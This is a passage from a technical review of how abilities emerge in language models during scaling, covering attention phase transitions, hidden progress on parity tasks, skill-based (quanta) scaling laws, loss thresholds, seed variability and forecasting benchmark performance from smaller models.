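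The head can spread its attention evenly over the sequence or concentrate it on the previous token, which is the copying pattern. With softmax attention, let $q$ be the weight on the copying pattern and $1-q$ the weight on the even pattern. In a sequence of $n$ tokens, the previous token then receives a share $q+(1-q)/n$ of the attention. The order parameter is $q$, and the control parameter is $D$, the number of training sequences.

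The theory is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to each attention pattern by weighing how well the pattern fits the training data against the size of the weights it requires. To reach a given $q$ with softmax, the score of the previous token must exceed the other scores by

$$\ln\frac{1+(n-1)q}{1-q}$$

and the penalty is proportional to the square of this gap. For $n=25$, the gap is 3.3 at $q=0.5$ and 5.4 at $q=0.9$. In longer sequences it grows roughly as $\ln n$. The benefit of copying is proportional to $D/n$, so copying becomes the better solution once D reaches a threshold that scales as

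$$D^* \propto n\,(\ln n)^2$$

when the vocabulary is fixed. Near $q=0$, however, the penalty rises much more steeply than the benefit. Expanding the formula there shows that, for long sequences, even attention remains locally stable until D is of order $n^2$. Two stable solutions therefore exist at the threshold, and the best $q$ jumps from one to the other.

Linear attention has no softmax, so uniform attention and copying have separate strengths, which both start at zero. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, uniform attention appears through a continuous phase transition when $D$ is of order $V^2$. Copying then grows gradually at around $n^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ sequences, without a second phase transition.

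The experiments largely agreed with the theory. With softmax attention, the loss of networks trained with Adam dropped abruptly at about 300 training sequences, and the predicted threshold tracked the drop across different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. With linear attention, the loss fell early, levelled off and then declined gradually. The timing of the early change is less clear, because the theory predicts it at about 23 sequences and the description of the experiments places it at about 100. The comparison for linear attention includes only the runs that reached the best solution.

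Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying with softmax is inherently unpredictable from observable quantities. That conclusion fits the two quantities they tracked, the attention pattern and the loss, in networks trained separately on increasing amounts of data. But anyone who knows the task and the training settings can use their formula to predict the threshold. The theory also suggests a test, which requires knowing which pattern to look for. Just below the threshold, copying is already locally stable, so a network that starts with a copying pattern might keep it, while ordinary networks would show no sign of it.

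The result applies to one layer trained with supervision on random tokens, in the limit of a very wide network. Adding a second layer could change the type of transition. The theory describes only the outcome of training at each D, so it doesn't rule out warning signs within a single run.

### Progress before the loss falls

Experiments on single runs have found such signs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity, a single parity puzzle with $k$ relevant bits out of $n$. A guess based on even one wrong bit is no better than chance, so finding only some of the right bits gives no improvement in accuracy to guide the search. The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

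Barak and colleagues show that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the beginning, so the weights on those bits grow steadily during the plateau. If the network were instead searching at random, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and hardly on which random examples the network received.

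One architecture that Barak and colleagues study multiplies $k$ linear functions of the input, and it shows why this growth stays hidden. In a simplified version, each function has one relevant bit, and the output's correlation with the answer is the product of the $k$ weights on those bits. For $k=3$, raising every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the correlation only from 0.001 to 0.125, but raising them all to 0.9 brings it to 0.73. Barak and colleagues prove that, for large enough problems, gradient flow on this architecture has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of the time before it succeeds. A measure based on the weights improves throughout that time. The S-shaped curves of independent skills also begin with growth too small to affect the loss.

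In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph. On six of the tasks, the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute barely improved over a wide range of compute and then fell rapidly. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect intermediate results, such as the carry bit in addition, in the network's internal activations. Probes could often detect these "quiet features" before the loss dropped.

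To test whether the networks used the features, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction that each probe had found.

| Task and feature | Loss before removal | Loss after removal | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.031 | $7.8\times10^{-10}$ |
| 32-bit addition, next input bit | $1.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.79 | $3.5\times10^{-5}$ |
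| 16-bit addition, next input bit | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | $8.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Breadth-first search, queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

The third row is an exception, which shows that a probe can detect information that the network doesn't need. Many quiet features also became harder to detect again at the highest compute levels, perhaps because the network had come to represent them differently. Naidu and colleagues show that the features can appear before the drop and often matter for performance, but they don't show how long afterwards the drop comes. Finding the features also required knowing a standard algorithm for each task, and nobody knows one for most of a language model's abilities.

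### What to monitor for each mechanism

Even when one measurement gives no warning, there may be a warning elsewhere. In the parity experiments, the weights contained information that the loss didn't show, and for softmax copying, a threshold can be calculated even though it isn't visible in the loss.

| Mechanism | What to monitor | Is warning possible in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps must all succeed | Success on each step, and whether failures coincide | Yes, if the steps are known |
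| Rare skills wait for common ones | Progress on the more common skills, and noise in training | Yes, if their relative frequencies are known |
| One skill builds on others | Progress on the prerequisites | Yes, though the notice may be short |
| Random combinations of skills | Excess loss | Only a lower bound for most combinations, none for a chosen one |
| Skills join into a large connected group | Average number of other skills each skill combines with | Yes, as the average approaches 1 |
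| Continuous transition, as in linear attention | Variation of the order parameter between runs | Yes, because the variation grows |
| Sudden transition, as in softmax copying | The calculated data threshold, or whether a planted pattern survives | Not from the loss or attention pattern; possibly from the theory |
| Hidden growth of weights, as in sparse parity | Weights on the relevant inputs | Yes, with a suitable measure |
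| Quiet features in algorithmic tasks | Probes for intermediate results | Often, if the algorithm is known, but without a date for the jump |

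## Testing the skill models on real language models

Tracking prerequisites, or waiting for a rare skill's turn, makes sense only if a language model learns separate skills. Parity puzzles are separate by construction, but nobody has a list of the skills that make up English. For the skill account to hold in a language model, four things have to be true:

1. The skills are separable. Some part of the network serves one group of predictions, and damaging it harms that group and little else.
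2. The frequencies with which text uses the skills fall as a power law, and the tail exponent α matches the measured exponent for model size.
3. Models learn the skills in order of frequency, at least when the skills are equally hard.
4. Each skill appears abruptly as N, D or T grows.

Each condition needs separate evidence, because a model could learn separable skills gradually, or learn them abruptly in an order unrelated to their frequency.

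### Why the total loss cannot decide

Any smoothly falling loss curve is exactly a sum of sudden drops. Let $E(x)$ be the excess loss at scale $x$, falling to zero as $x$ grows. Then

$$E(x) = \int_x^\infty w(s)\,ds, \qquad w(s) = -E'(s)$$

We can read $w(s)\,ds$ as the loss that disappears when the model reaches scale $s$ and suddenly learns the corresponding skills. But the same $E(x)$ describes a model in which the loss on every token falls smoothly, as the average does. Both readings fit any falling curve, so even a perfect power law in the total loss is no evidence for either.

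The two accounts differ in how the loss is spread over tokens. Suppose all tokens start with the same excess loss and the average excess has fallen by half. If each token depends on one skill, the excess has fallen to zero on half the tokens and hasn't changed on the rest. If learning is smooth, the excess has halved on every token.

A token may depend on many skills. If 50 skills each remove 2% of a token's excess loss, its loss curve has 50 tiny steps, which measurements at seven model sizes can't distinguish from a smooth decline. The account therefore predicts less about any loss curve as it allows more skills per token.

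### Sudden drops on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text kept out of training. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, as one would expect if scaling adds finished skills. But these tokens contribute almost nothing to the mean. Most of it comes from tokens to which the model gave a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,000, and the losses did not fall into two groups, learned and unlearned, as they do for parity puzzles. (Some tokens are less predictable than others even for a perfect model, which would blur the two groups if they existed.)

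The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens and improved at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues interpret the first kind of token as depending on one skill and the second as depending on many, but they point out that this interpretation assumes that skills are discrete. They had only one training run per model size, so a sharp drop could also be noise. If one curve in 100,000 looked like a jump by accident, 10 million tokens would include 100 convincing examples. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps.

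Averaging over similar examples removes some of this noise. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split the loss by groups of examples and found frequent breakthroughs that are not visible in the overall average. This is better evidence for abrupt learning than single tokens can give, but it is weaker evidence for discrete skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) points out that a breakthrough on a task could be one reusable computation or several partly learned ones arriving together. A search for groups whose loss drops suddenly will also find some by chance, so a convincing group should show the drop in a second training run too.

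Experiments by Minniti and colleagues show what stronger evidence would look like. They trained a network on 64 parity puzzles of different frequencies, and the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on one puzzle. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. Knowing one of the two parities settles the answer half the time and otherwise leaves two equally likely answers, so a network that has learned only one should have a loss of half a bit. The loss on the task they singled out paused near that level, then dropped to zero when the network learned the shared parity. The skill account predicts both the number of steps and the height of the pause, and matching both by accident is much harder than matching a sharp drop. No comparable prediction exists for a language model, because nobody knows which skills are needed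 to predict a given token.

### Looking for separate parts

To find the skills inside a language model, Michaud and colleagues used gradients. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, then changing that part should affect both, so their gradients should point in similar directions. The method has four steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts with a loss below 0.1, leaving out those it could simply copy from earlier in the text.
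2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token and scale it to length 1.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to put tokens with small angles between them into the same group.

With 400 clusters, many were coherent. One consisted of predictions that continue a numerical sequence. A cluster from a model trained on TinyStories consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day". Most clusters in the Pythia model contained only one output token, though usually for a consistent reason.

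These clusters show that gradients contain information about what a model is doing, but they are weak evidence that the model has separate parts. The algorithm puts every token in exactly one cluster, although Michaud and colleagues think most tokens depend on several skills. It also returns however many clusters the user specifies, such as 400. To show that the parts are separate, researchers would have to disable the part responsible for one cluster and show that the model still predicts other tokens well.

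Minniti and colleagues went further with a much simpler task, training a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to write, for example, 346 as "three hundred forty six". They then analysed which training updates had helped which predictions, and explained the pattern with 13 units, each either in use or not on a given prediction. They used these units to build a second network with 36% as many parameters, which chose the same next word as the original in 85% of cases. Deleting the messages between units did substantial damage.

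However, that damage was to the substitute network, and the original might work differently inside. The method also assumes that each unit is either on or off, and the number of units depends on when the analysis stops. A minimum contribution of 3% gave 13 units, while a finer version gave 22. Minniti and colleagues have not tried the method on natural language, and they leave open whether a second training run would produce the same units.

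### The measured tail

If clusters correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank $k$ as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.083 for model size, which implies a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank. They found a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and describe the result as tentative support.

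With an error of 0.2, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the excess loss could take between 5 times and 33 million times as many parameters.

The method was also tested on a network trained on parity puzzles whose frequencies had a known slope of −1.4, and it recovered a slope of about −1.1. If it flattens the slope for language too, the true slope is steeper than the measured −1.24 and further from the expected value.

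The expected slope is uncertain because it comes from a fit without a loss floor. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent in Barkeshli and colleagues' Pythia fits, and including one would move the expected slope to around −1.15. Exponents for loss over training time give an even wider range of expected slopes. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 for the total loss of Pythia models during training, below the 0.077 that α = 0.083 predicts. But fits with a floor gave exponents near one third for the same family, which in the skill model would mean α = 0.5 and a slope of −1.5. A measured slope of −1.24 therefore can't confirm or refute the prediction until someone establishes which exponent it should match.

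The sample is also limited to predictions that the smallest model already makes with confidence, but the improvement from 19 million parameters upward depends on skills that this model lacks. Even a perfect measurement would therefore describe only the common skills, and any claim about the rare ones would be an extrapolation.

### The order in which models learn

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is the most extensive test of the order in which language models learn skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the one-third law, designed 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. They also designed 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten open models in four families, with 410 million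 to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy was above 80%.

The order was similar across models. Copying came first, then changes of case, word forms, translation and finally many harder tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64.

This figure probably overstates the agreement. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. The dozen composite tasks that end by reversing a word usually stayed at zero, so models agree about them without showing any common order of learning. If two models were tested on 90 tasks, both failed to learn the same 30, and they learned the other 60 in completely unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.69.

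The result also depends on the threshold. When a task counted as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. Liu and colleagues reasonably reply that a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score without any real competence. But a fixed threshold raises the correlation when models merely find the same tests hard. Models do seem to learn tasks in a common order, though a less strict one than a correlation of 0.81 suggests.

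The skill account requires this order to follow frequency, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how often training text uses each skill. They compared two models trained on very different mixtures, Crystal on a lot of code and Amber mainly on ordinary language, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two orders. If frequency alone set the order, the two should have differed more, unless both mixtures use these simple skills at similar relative rates. An obvious alternative explanation is that the order depends on how difficult the skills are.

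Minniti and colleagues include both factors. In their theory, the time to learn a skill is

$$T_k \propto \frac{\kappa_k}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the skill's frequency and $\kappa_k$ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. For parity puzzles of equal difficulty, more frequent ones came earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When some puzzles were built from others, the data could reverse the order. If the network saw a composite puzzle 1.1 times as often as its component, it learned the component first. At 5 times as often, it usually learned the composite first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the component.

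This rule is more realistic than frequency alone, but harder to refute. Almost any order fits if we can choose each $\kappa_k$ after seeing the order, so a test would have to measure difficulty independently, before training.

Composite tasks in language models also mostly emerged after their components. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite emerged no earlier than any component. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 before both. A random order would put the composite last only about a third of the time. However, a composite task is harder than its parts, so it would usually cross a fixed threshold later even if learning the parts didn't help.

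The models' internal activity gives better evidence of shared machinery. Liu and colleagues averaged each model's activations while it solved a task, and used the similarity between these averages to predict a composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the typical error grew by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. Composite tasks evidently share something that their components lack, and a list of independent skills leaves it out.

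None of this shows whether the improvement is abrupt. About 20 checkpoints cover up to a trillion tokens, so neighbouring measurements are tens of billions of tokens apart, and a gradual improvement could easily start and finish between two of them.

### A joint law for limited data

The skill account may be useful for predicting loss even if its picture of learning is wrong. One application is training on a limited supply of text, which the model reads several times. Here D counts only unique tokens. In the original skill model, the number of skills learned is the smaller of two limits, $n_N \propto N$ from model size and $n_D \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ from data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, replace this hard limit with a soft one:

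$$\frac{1}{n^{\rho}} = \frac{1}{n_N^{\rho}} + \frac{1}{n_D^{\rho}}, \qquad L = L_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

If both limits are 10,000 skills, the network learns 5,000 with $\rho = 1$, about 8,400 with $\rho = 4$, and all 10,000 with a very large $\rho$. Xu and colleagues credit the $\rho = 1$ version, the Quanta law, to Michaud. In their own version, SoftQ, they fit $\rho$ to the data.

They trained five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. They tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay for each of the 20 combinations. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that moving from 100 to 400 million tokens helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In the experiments, the extra tokens helped large models more, as one would expect if small models lack the capacity to learn all they could from the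 added text.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the loss. The comparison includes Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 law for repeated data and a second set of runs by Kim and colleagues.

| Law | Fitted numbers | All 20 runs | 400-million-token runs, predicted from the rest | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
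| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law outperforms Hoffmann's with one fewer parameter, so its advantage isn't due only to flexibility. But the advantage comes from the coupling between N and D, which doesn't require discrete skills. Maloney and colleagues' law for linear regression also has such a coupling, even though learning there is entirely smooth. SoftQ is also a special case of Videau and colleagues' formula, with $a_N = \rho$, $a_D = \rho/(\alpha+1)$ and $k = \alpha/\rho$. The skill model adds only the constraint that the ratio of $a_N$ to $a_D$ is $\alpha+1$.

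These runs can hardly test that ratio. For an infinitely large model, the fitted law is $L = 0.306 + 2.249\,D^{-0.125}$, with D in billions of tokens. This implies α = 0.143, so the exponents for model size and data are nearly equal. A curve with a data exponent of 0.143 and a floor of 0.65 stays within 0.002 of the original between 100 and 400 million tokens. A law with equal exponents would therefore fit the infinite-model limit about as well, and the floor could be twice as high.

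The fitted floor is also implausible, since estimates from the Chinchilla runs are between 1.7 and 1.8. Different text and tokenisers make the comparison rough, but probably don't explain a gap of this size. SoftQ is a good tool for comparing training methods within the measured range. Xu and colleagues used it to estimate that also training on partly masked text has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. SoftQ would be less reliable for extrapolating to a trillion tokens.

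### The argument from Olmo Hybrid

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) use a count of learned tasks to explain why one architecture learns faster than another. They took Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter transformer, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones, which update a fixed-size memory as they process the text. They prove that the hybrid can solve some formal problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer.

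The skill model offers an explanation for why a better ability to follow code should help with a general knowledge test. Xu and colleagues note that Merrill and colleagues' theory has the same scaling limits as the Quanta law. Suppose that the new layers halve the number of parameters needed for half of all skills. A network of the same size then has room for a third more skills, including some that the new layers do not help with directly. The exponent stays the same, so the number of parameters needed should fall by a constant factor.

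In the simplest skill model, though, this explanation of the MMLU gain works only if model size is what limits performance. Reducing the number of examples one skill needs doesn't change how many the others need. The measured saving is in tokens, at a nearly fixed model size, so the explanation also requires either that the limits from model size and data interact, as in the soft law, or that skills build on one another.

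The benchmark results do not clearly favour the explanation either. After the main phase of training, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code, at 17.1 against 19.6. After further training on selected data, it was slightly ahead on code, at 32.9 against 32.1. Based on the proof, one would look for gains in code first, but the clearest gains were elsewhere. This doesn't refute the argument, because writing code is a different task from the formal problems in the proof.

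A recurrent layer that approximates text better, without learning discrete skills, could reduce the number of tokens needed by the same amount. To tell the explanations apart, one could train both architectures at several sizes with plentiful data and record which tasks each has learned. If the skill explanation is right, the hybrid should also learn unrelated tasks at smaller sizes than the other architecture does, and this advantage should disappear in models large enough to learn all of them.

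## Forecasting a capability from smaller models

Without a list of a language model's skills, a forecast for one ability has to start from things developers can measure on smaller models. The usual method has four steps:

1. Fit a curve with a floor to the losses of small runs, and extend it to the planned run.
2. Measure a graded score for the task on the same small runs, one that can improve while the final answers are still wrong. A common choice is the task loss, which is the cross-entropy on the tokens of the correct answer. Then fit the relation between this score and the overall loss.
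3. Convert the predicted task loss into the score that people will report, such as the share of answers that are entirely correct.
4. Carry the uncertainty through every step, and give the result as a range.

Suppose the small runs predict an overall loss of 2.00 for the planned model, give or take 0.02. On those runs, the task loss was 1.5 times the amount by which the overall loss exceeded 1.8, so the predicted task loss is 0.30. The error of 0.02 becomes 0.03 after this conversion, and the fitted relation adds an error of its own, say 0.04. If the two are independent, the combined error is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. A model that samples its output writes all $m$ tokens of an answer correctly with probability $e^{-m L_{\text{task}}}$, which gives these forecasts:

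| Tokens in the answer | Predicted accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 70% to 78% |
| 5 | 22% | 17% to 29% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.09% to 0.67% |

Every row has the same uncertainty about the task loss, but for the longest answers the top of the range is more than seven times the bottom.

The conversion also has to be done question by question. If half the questions have a task loss of zero and the other half 0.6, the average is 0.30, but the accuracy on five-token answers is 52%, rather than the 22% it would be if every question had a loss of 0.30. For multiple-choice tests, the conversion requires the wrong options' probabilities as well, because the correct option can rise from 20% to 35% and remain below a wrong one at 40%.

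### Do harsh metrics create the jumps?

The third step is the subject of a long dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that models usually improve smoothly and that the conversion to a harsh score makes the improvement look sudden. If the loss on each answer token falls as a power law in model size, the accuracy on answers of $m$ tokens is

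$$\exp\left[-m\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{a}\right]$$

The table uses $a=0.5$, $N_c$ = 1 billion and five-token answers.

| Parameters | Probability of each correct token | Answers entirely correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy seems to rise suddenly after 1 billion parameters. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because with 100 questions the 1-billion-parameter model has about an even chance of scoring exactly zero.

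Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. They also produced artificial jumps in the measured performance of image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

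They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, where two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those metrics, since two widely used metrics would account for most of the cases anyway. In a more direct test, they took tasks where the multiple-choice scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The jumps disappeared.

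The formula they used to search for jumps can also miss large ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula divides the full range, 85 points, by the typical step between neighbouring models, 10 points. The result, 8.5, is below the threshold for emergence, even though the final jump is 70 points.

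Someone who needs correct sums still sees a sudden improvement, whatever causes the jump. The critique matters for forecasting because, if the task loss falls smoothly, the small models already provide the information needed to predict when accuracy will rise. If the graded score is also flat, the second step has no trend to extrapolate.

### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks where a graded score was flat. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems), it stayed at chance until the overall loss fell to about 2.2.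 Performance followed the same curve against loss for models of different sizes.

Du and colleagues repeated the test with smoother scores on the two exam collections, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. It improved because the models had learned to spread their guesses evenly, without learning anything about the answers.

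This is good evidence against the view that harsh metrics explain every jump. But it doesn't cover the mathematics problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match, and it doesn't explain the threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. However, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, so Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder.

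If an ability appears when the loss falls to $L^*$, the loss law gives the model size at which it appears, for a fixed amount of data:

$$N^* = N_c\,(L^*-L_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

Small errors in $L^*$ cause large errors in the forecast. If the floor is 1.8, the exponent is 0.35 and the threshold $L^*$ is between 2.15 and 2.25, the largest possible $N^*$ is twice the smallest. For compute, with an exponent of 0.18, the factor is four.

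A small model trained for a long time can locate the threshold with relatively little compute. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also crossed it, and its whole training run used about one eighteenth as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter model's. But until some model has crossed the threshold, the flat scores don't show where it is. The value of 2.2 also can't be applied to models with different training text or a different tokeniser, because their losses aren't comparable.

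### Abrupt learning within a run

Some of the best evidence for real jumps comes from within individual training runs. Because threshold scores can mislead, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous internal measurements, and still reports discontinuous changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026) also identifies what changes inside the network.

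The researchers compared neighbouring checkpoints of Pythia models, one from just before a capability appeared and one from just after. The probability of the correct next token was very small in the first and much higher in the second. This alone doesn't show that the loss fell suddenly, because probability is a nonlinear function of loss. A steady fall in loss from 9 to 0 would also produce a late jump in probability.

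They therefore copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential attention heads recovered most of the improvement. For example, when the task was to repeat a sequence, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. The earlier model could evidently already do most of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

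An artificial task gave cleaner evidence, because the researchers knew which bits the model should attend to. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 parities, each depending on 3 of 16 input bits. Its loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and each drop came when the model learned which bits mattered for one output. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the correct bits, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once, which a change of metric couldn't have caused.

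### Why one run per size can mislead

Some runs of the smaller Pythia models learned the repetition task and others never did, while all ten runs learned it at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. For a model near the limit of what it can learn, success therefore depends partly on the training seed, which sets the model's random starting weights and the order of its data.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measured this variation by training 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, with up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The runs fell into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed almost completely. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually over most of the range, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

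Highly successful runs still required a minimum model size. They first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series of models. But the most common result didn't change until the models were considerably larger, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain it. It also appeared in a more realistic experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter version 80 times, then continued training each copy on news text with 10% MMLU data. One group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The loss on MMLU also split into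 groups, while the training loss had a single smooth peak. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around chance or better. Much of this split concerns the answer format, though, so it may not show how much knowledge or reasoning would vary across full training runs.

Suppose that the chance of learning a task rises steadily over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If we train one model of each size, there is a 57% chance of a single clean jump, with failure at every size below some point and success at every size above it. Chance determines where the jump appears. There is also a 41% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, which could look like a harmful effect of scale.

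A forecast for one large run should therefore be a probability. For example, it might give a 60% chance that the model learns the task, with an expected accuracy of 85% if it does and near zero if it doesn't. Hardly any run would score close to the average of 51%. Estimating such probabilities takes many small runs. Even if ten out of ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

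### How often benchmark scores scale predictably

Developers also want to know how well forecasts work on ordinary benchmarks, and two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite answers. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute. After rescaling the accuracy $Q$ so that guessing counts as zero, they fitted

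$$-\ln Q = A\,C^{-a}$$

This has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' accuracy formula, with compute in place of model size. It gives an S-shaped curve that can rise steeply and still be predictable. The team at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They used the smaller runs to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

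*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), which had proposed a law for average performance and left individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

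| | Krajewski and colleagues | Lourie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12 popular benchmarks | 46 tasks from an earlier study |
| Models | New runs with one training recipe | Existing runs on several text collections |
| Accuracy predicted from | Training compute | Loss on a separate text |
| Expected shape | S-shaped curve | Straight line after transforming the loss |
| Test | Forecasts for larger runs | Closeness of fit |

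Much of the disagreement comes from these differences. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks and fitted the curve only to runs at least 5 points above chance, so their results apply to abilities that have already started to appear. When they trained on web text with little code or mathematics, accuracy on those subjects stayed at chance. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden improvement as unpredictable because a straight line can't describe it, although an S-shaped curve might fit some of those tasks. The 39% therefore applies to one set of models and one shape of curve, not to forecasting in general.

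Their other results are harder to dismiss. On one task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Scores on a commonsense test rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used some of the same training text but a different number of answer choices. A forecaster therefore has to check that a task scales predictably in the same set-up as the planned run.

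Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct method with two versions of the staged method, which first predicts the task loss and then converts it to accuracy. In this comparison, the direct forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average. The staged forecasts had larger average errors, 4.4 and 4.7 points, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second. The direct method is therefore better once several small models score clearly above chance. Before then, the direct method has almost nothing to fit, and only a graded score can show progress.

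### Better measurements on small models

The average loss over general text is a poor graded score for a specialised task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well models predict each next token in expert solutions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the correct next step. The paper calculates 80 statistics of this type, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five choices, and trains a simple program to rank models by them.

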